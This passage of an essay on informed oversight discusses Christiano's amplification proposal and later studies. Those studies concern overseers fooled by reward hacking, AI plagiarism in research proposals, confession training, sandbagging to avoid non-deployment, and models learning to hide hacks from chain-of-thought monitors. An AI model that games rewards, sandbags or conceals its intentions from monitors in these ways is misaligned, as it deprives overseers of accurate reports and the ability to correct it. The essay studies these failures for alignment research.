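where Φ is any sufficiently simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever we hear about what H and A believe, our best guess about X is what we expect H's estimate to be.

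Suppose the overseer H thinks there is a 10% chance that A copied a picture, while A thinks the chance is 95%. If H dominated A, we would stay at 10% even after learning what A believed. But with an ordinary overseer, we would side with A, since A was there. So an ordinary overseer, however clever, doesn't dominate A.

Giving H everything A knows would close the gap in direct supervision. Let U(a) be the true value of an action, and let H reward A with 𝔼ᴴ[U(a)], H's expectation of that value. Suppose A chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ earns more. Then H expects a₁ to be better, and because we trust H over A, we expect that too, even if we know what A believes about both actions. A copied picture would no longer earn a high score, because H would know whatever A knew about the copying. The argument assumes that A chooses the action with the higher reward, which a trained system might not do in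 situations unlike its training.

No single overseer could dominate every possible learner, so H has to become more capable as A does. Christiano wanted H to use A's training process as a hint, for example by seeing the training data and the network's internal activity. H wouldn't need to understand every detail of how A works. For example, running a linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data, is much easier than designing the same model by hand, but the resulting model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

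The harder cases are programs that a search has found simply because they predict well. Christiano imagined a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside it. The program arguably contains a great deal of information about Alice and Bob, but all of it is in terms of atoms. H would have to work out which atoms make up Alice before it could use any of this information. Christiano hoped this would not be much harder than finding the program. He admitted that his reasoning was speculative, and he worried most about computations that work but are opaque.

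A definition that covers only the finished learner's beliefs may also miss some deception. A training process might search for ways to deceive H and store the results in A as something like a lookup table. A lookup table hardly has beliefs, so H could satisfy the definition without knowing about the deception. *Nuances with ascription universality*, a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, addresses this by also counting the beliefs of any system that helped create A. The definition is easy to change, but H then has to understand the whole training process.

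### Why not reject whatever H does not understand?

On the Alignment Forum, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano why H couldn't give a low score to any action it didn't understand. This would limit A to H's level, but amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Suppose action X reliably gives good results, but H can't find out why. If such a strict overseer trains A, A never does X. By the time an amplified overseer understands X, A could be capable enough to find an action Y that is even harder to explain. A would always be less useful than a system built by less careful developers, and Christiano wanted a method that could compete with theirs.

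Wei Dai then asked why H couldn't see that X worked and approve it for that reason. But this brings back the original problem, since A may know that X only appears to work. Christiano gave the example of an AI that defends a computer network and earns a high reward whenever its user sees no sign of an attack. The AI searches for actions that lead to this result, such as disabling the user's means of detecting attacks.

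Christiano also didn't think the rule was clear. Any action has some consequences that H understands and others that it doesn't, so H can't simply divide actions into those it understands and those it doesn't. Asking A for an explanation helps only partly. H may need someone to point out what is wrong with an action, which A has no reason to do, and A may have learned patterns from its training data that are too complicated for any hint to convey.

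In his reply about X, Christiano mainly argues that strictness makes the system weaker. A developer who didn't mind that might still prefer the rule if H could apply it consistently. His point that the rule is unclear is a more serious objection, because a harmful side effect that H has never thought of won't make an action look confusing.

### What if training finds the flaws?

Wei Dai raised a different objection to the hope that H could protect itself by watching A think. Training might lead A to exploit a flaw in H's judgement without planning to, as with the learned preference for sunsets.

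Hubinger agreed that the concern was real and suggested that H inspect the model's history as well as the finished model. Suppose a flaw takes at least r training steps to exploit. An amplified copy of the model from before those steps could examine every version since, look for a developing exploit and restart training from just before it appeared. If H was unsure about a version but had found no exploit, the engineers could retrain the model to be more transparent. The plan works only if training changes the model gradually and H is not too easy to fool.

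Wei Dai wasn't convinced, because a simple training process with enough computing power might search for flaws more thoroughly than the model could, and future training methods might not be gradual. H would also have to recognise every kind of attack, and ruling out one kind wouldn't help much. Hubinger expected training to remain gradual, but said that how H should look for attacks was still a very open question.

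Hubinger and Wei Dai had different schemes in mind. Hubinger assumed that A would learn its answers by imitating the amplified overseer, and that H would inspect A only to keep it transparent. Wei Dai understood Christiano to want reinforcement learning for the answers too, which would let A exploit any flaw in how H judged them. Wei Dai was much more optimistic about Hubinger's version, and Hubinger said he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. But A may be unable to do what H does, which is a problem for imitation.

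## What tests on trained models have shown, 2018 to 2026

Amplification was only a proposal until 2018, when *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei) tested whether a learner could improve when supervised by an expert who works with copies of that learner.

### Learning puzzles without an outside reward

The team used five kinds of puzzle with definite answers. In one, the learner had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. In another, it was given a rule that matches each item on a list of 64 to an item on the same list, and had to work out which item it would reach by starting from a given item and applying the rule up to 63 times.

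The usual way to teach a model to solve such puzzles is to train it on correct answers. In this test, a short program took the place of the human expert. It could split a question into easier ones and look up single facts, but it couldn't solve the hard questions directly.

Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 13 applications of the rule. The program queries the learner for where item 5 ends up after 6 applications, and the learner outputs item 40. The program then queries it for where item 40 ends up after 6 more, gets item 12, and looks up where the rule sends item 12. The learner trains to give that final answer directly.

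At first the learner answers at random, so the answers to long questions are nonsense. But the program can handle two or three applications on its own by looking up each step. Once the learner has copied those answers, the group can handle four to seven applications, and so on.

A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions, so the team consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification also learned to solve the puzzles, but it needed modestly more training steps than training on correct answers and about twice as much computation per question.

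This supports one assumption behind the loop, that a group can remain more capable than its members and keep improving them. Mistakes did accumulate a little on the 64-item permutation puzzle, where the group was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the learner was on the easier ones they depended on. If the group needs two answers and each is right 99% of the time, both are right about 98% of the time.

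However, the experiment trained the learner to imitate the group by predicting its answers, and used no reward. The learner therefore gained nothing from an answer that only looked right. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the group and training the learner to maximise it. They left that version, in which the reward engineering problem arises, for later.

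They also acknowledged that the puzzles don't test whether people can split up real problems. Their example is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Someone has to judge how much low cost matters compared with reliability, which a program can't look up.

### Overseers who misjudge what happened

Some other experiments that did use rewards produced the failure Christiano expected from direct supervision. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists several. In one, from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and people rewarded it because it looked like a grasp. They were far smarter than the system controlling the hand, but they couldn't see how far away the ball was.

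In a 2024 experiment, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another experiment that year, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete.

Lang and Forré propose correcting the feedback instead of informing the overseer. Suppose a grasp is worth 1, and the overseer gives a score of 1 to a hand that is only in front of the ball. If the engineers know that the overseer believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can assign that score to grasping and train the hand to grasp.

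In their formal version, each transcript ξ has features ω, such as "the hand holds the ball". Let λ(ξ, ω) be how far the feature is really present, ε(o, ω) how far the overseer believes it is present after seeing observation o, and R(ω) how much the overseer values it. Then

true value = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω), and feedback = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω).

In theory, if the engineers know ε and λ and have feedback on a wide enough range of observations, they can work out R and use it with λ to compute the true value. They know λ for the robot hand because the simulator records where the ball is. For the copied picture, λ would have to include whether A copied it, which is the fact that H was missing.

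### Copying in AI-written research

Research proposals are a realistic version of the copied picture example, because originality matters and the number of possible sources is enormous. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume that 50 research documents written by language models were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and 14 were examples that earlier studies had showcased.

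They scored each document from 1 for completely original to 5 for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose papers were the supposed sources, and they confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes the cases in which nobody could reach those researchers.

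One showcased proposal used a "resonance graph" that was the "weighted adjacency matrix" from an existing paper under a new name. The expert reviewers in the earlier study had missed this. They had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones, but they were judging novelty and feasibility and weren't looking for sources.

Telling experts to presume guilt might make them see copying where there is none, and the source authors did lower four scores by two points or more. They may also be quick to recognise their own ideas in other people's work. Still, the scores and explanations are public, so anyone can compare the documents.

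Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then tested whether two language models could detect the copying under three conditions.

| What the detector could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of an academic database | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

OpenScholar, an academic search system covering 45 million papers, and the commercial service Turnitin each received 36 of the copies and caught none.

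The detectors were good at recognising a copy when shown its source, but much worse at finding the source. Christiano predicted this for an overseer who has to consider every picture A might have copied.

The detection rate in the middle row may not carry over to real cases, because GPT-4o made the test copies from single papers, which makes them easier to catch. In the earlier illustration, original work earned 0.7 and an undetected copy earned 0.9, so copying earns less than original work once H catches more than about 22% of copies. The system that wrote the 36 new proposals had a similar search built in, which discarded only about 1% of what the system generated. The source authors confirmed copying in 7 of the 36. If those 36 are typical, the search caught roughly one copy in twenty. The test also contained no original proposals, so it doesn't measure how often a detector would punish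 honest work.

The models may not have known they were copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new proposals, and from memory it recognised almost none of GPT-4o's disguised copies. If a learner can't tell that its idea is borrowed, asking it won't help, although it also can't deliberately exploit the overseer's ignorance. The system retrieves relevant papers before it writes, so engineers could give the overseer that list, much like showing H which painting A looked at. The list would miss anything the model had memorised. The study tests whether an overseer can detect copying, but it didn't train a model on the experts' scores, so it doesn't show whether such a reward would teach a model to copy.

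### A separate reward for confessing

Christiano had suggested rewarding a learner's explanations separately from its actions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that does part of this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is prompted for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.

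The confession never affects the reward for the answer, unlike the explanation in Christiano's version, which H reads before scoring the action. A model that cheats keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a second reward for admitting it, so A would still learn to copy. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

The reward for confessing applies only to the confession, so the model has no reason to misbehave just to have something to disclose, as it would if confessing earned a bonus added to the score.

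OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all answers, including good ones, so the share of bad answers it didn't confess to would be higher. Most of the failures to confess occurred when the model was confused or hadn't detected its mistake.

Another experiment used a judge that was easy to fool because it was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge got worse at noticing failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

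Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, use a small calculation to explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess to it. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. Suppose lying in the confession also works 50% of the time. Admitting the trick then earns more than lying if the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, which is likely because the model can show exactly what it did.

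This depends on how often a lie would fail. In the copied picture example, H catches one copy in a thousand, so a false claim of originality succeeds 99.9% of the time. Even if H accepts every true confession, honesty earns 1 and lying earns an average of 0.999. Training might never pick up so small a difference. A confession is easy to check because it names a particular fault. To check a denial, the judge has to look for every possible fault, which is the original problem. Confessions may therefore work best on cheating that a judge had a fair chance of catching anyway.

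In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to report that it had failed an objective. Before training, it had often reported that it was unsure.

Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, but the motive is the important part for informed oversight, since an overseer can find wrong answers without help.

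### Rewards that depend on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the overseer another way to see how the learner reached its action. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to catch it cheating on coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o succeeded despite being the weaker model because it could see o3-mini's reasoning, which is consistent with Christiano's demonstration that even a smarter overseer can fail for lack of information.

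The researchers also made an AI monitor part of the training reward. This is close to what amplification needs, since an AI system helps to judge the learner. A small amount of optimisation made the agents more capable and better aligned, but with enough optimisation pressure, models learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

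Google has since reported a similar effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning.

During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so training on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

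Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, it took 126 at the end and mentioned 80. The number it did not mention would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, but an overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier findings were inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

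### Should the reward depend on thoughts?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks rewards should depend on what a system is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward in the literature is behaviorist, and he expects all behaviorist rewards to lead eventually to AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

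Byrnes argues that a penalty for stealing is, in practice, a penalty for getting caught stealing. A system in training will sometimes break a small rule unnoticed and do better as a result. It gradually learns that breaking rules is good whenever nobody finds out, and it may apply that lesson to much larger opportunities, such as copying itself onto the internet. His argument is mainly about future systems that learn as human brains do, but he thinks it applies equally to language models if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning.

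Byrnes takes people as evidence that another kind of reward is possible. Most people would refuse to press a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, even if it earned their spouse a small treat and nobody would ever know. He thinks that human social drives respond to thoughts as well as events, so that merely believing a friend is suffering feels bad, and imagining a friend's approval feels good. These drives therefore still work when a person knows they won't be caught.

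This resembles Christiano's hope that the overseer could give a picture a lower score after seeing why the AI had added the sunset. Christiano treated such transparency as one remedy for an overseer's ignorance. Byrnes makes a stronger claim, because he expects rewards without this feature to produce schemers.

Mowshowitz defends the opposite rule, though he wasn't replying to Byrnes. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to detect misbehaviour, because training on those methods teaches the model to evade them. The Google run supports his argument and also fits Byrnes's point about getting caught, since the model kept taking shortcuts but learned to avoid the words that revealed them.

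Byrnes could answer that written reasoning is the wrong thing to reward. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and keep the same plan, while the drives he describes respond to the plan itself. But rewarding the plan would require tools that recognise it in a network's internal activity, and training would favour any change in that activity that made the tools misidentify the plan. Byrnes himself warns that training tends to fit a system's motives too closely to its reward, including the reward's errors, and he has no neat solution.

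His proposal therefore depends on whether a learner finds it easier to give up a plan than to hide it from the reward. In Google's run, hiding it was easier. People do both. Someone who would never press the button may still buy cheap clothes and avoid thinking about who made them.
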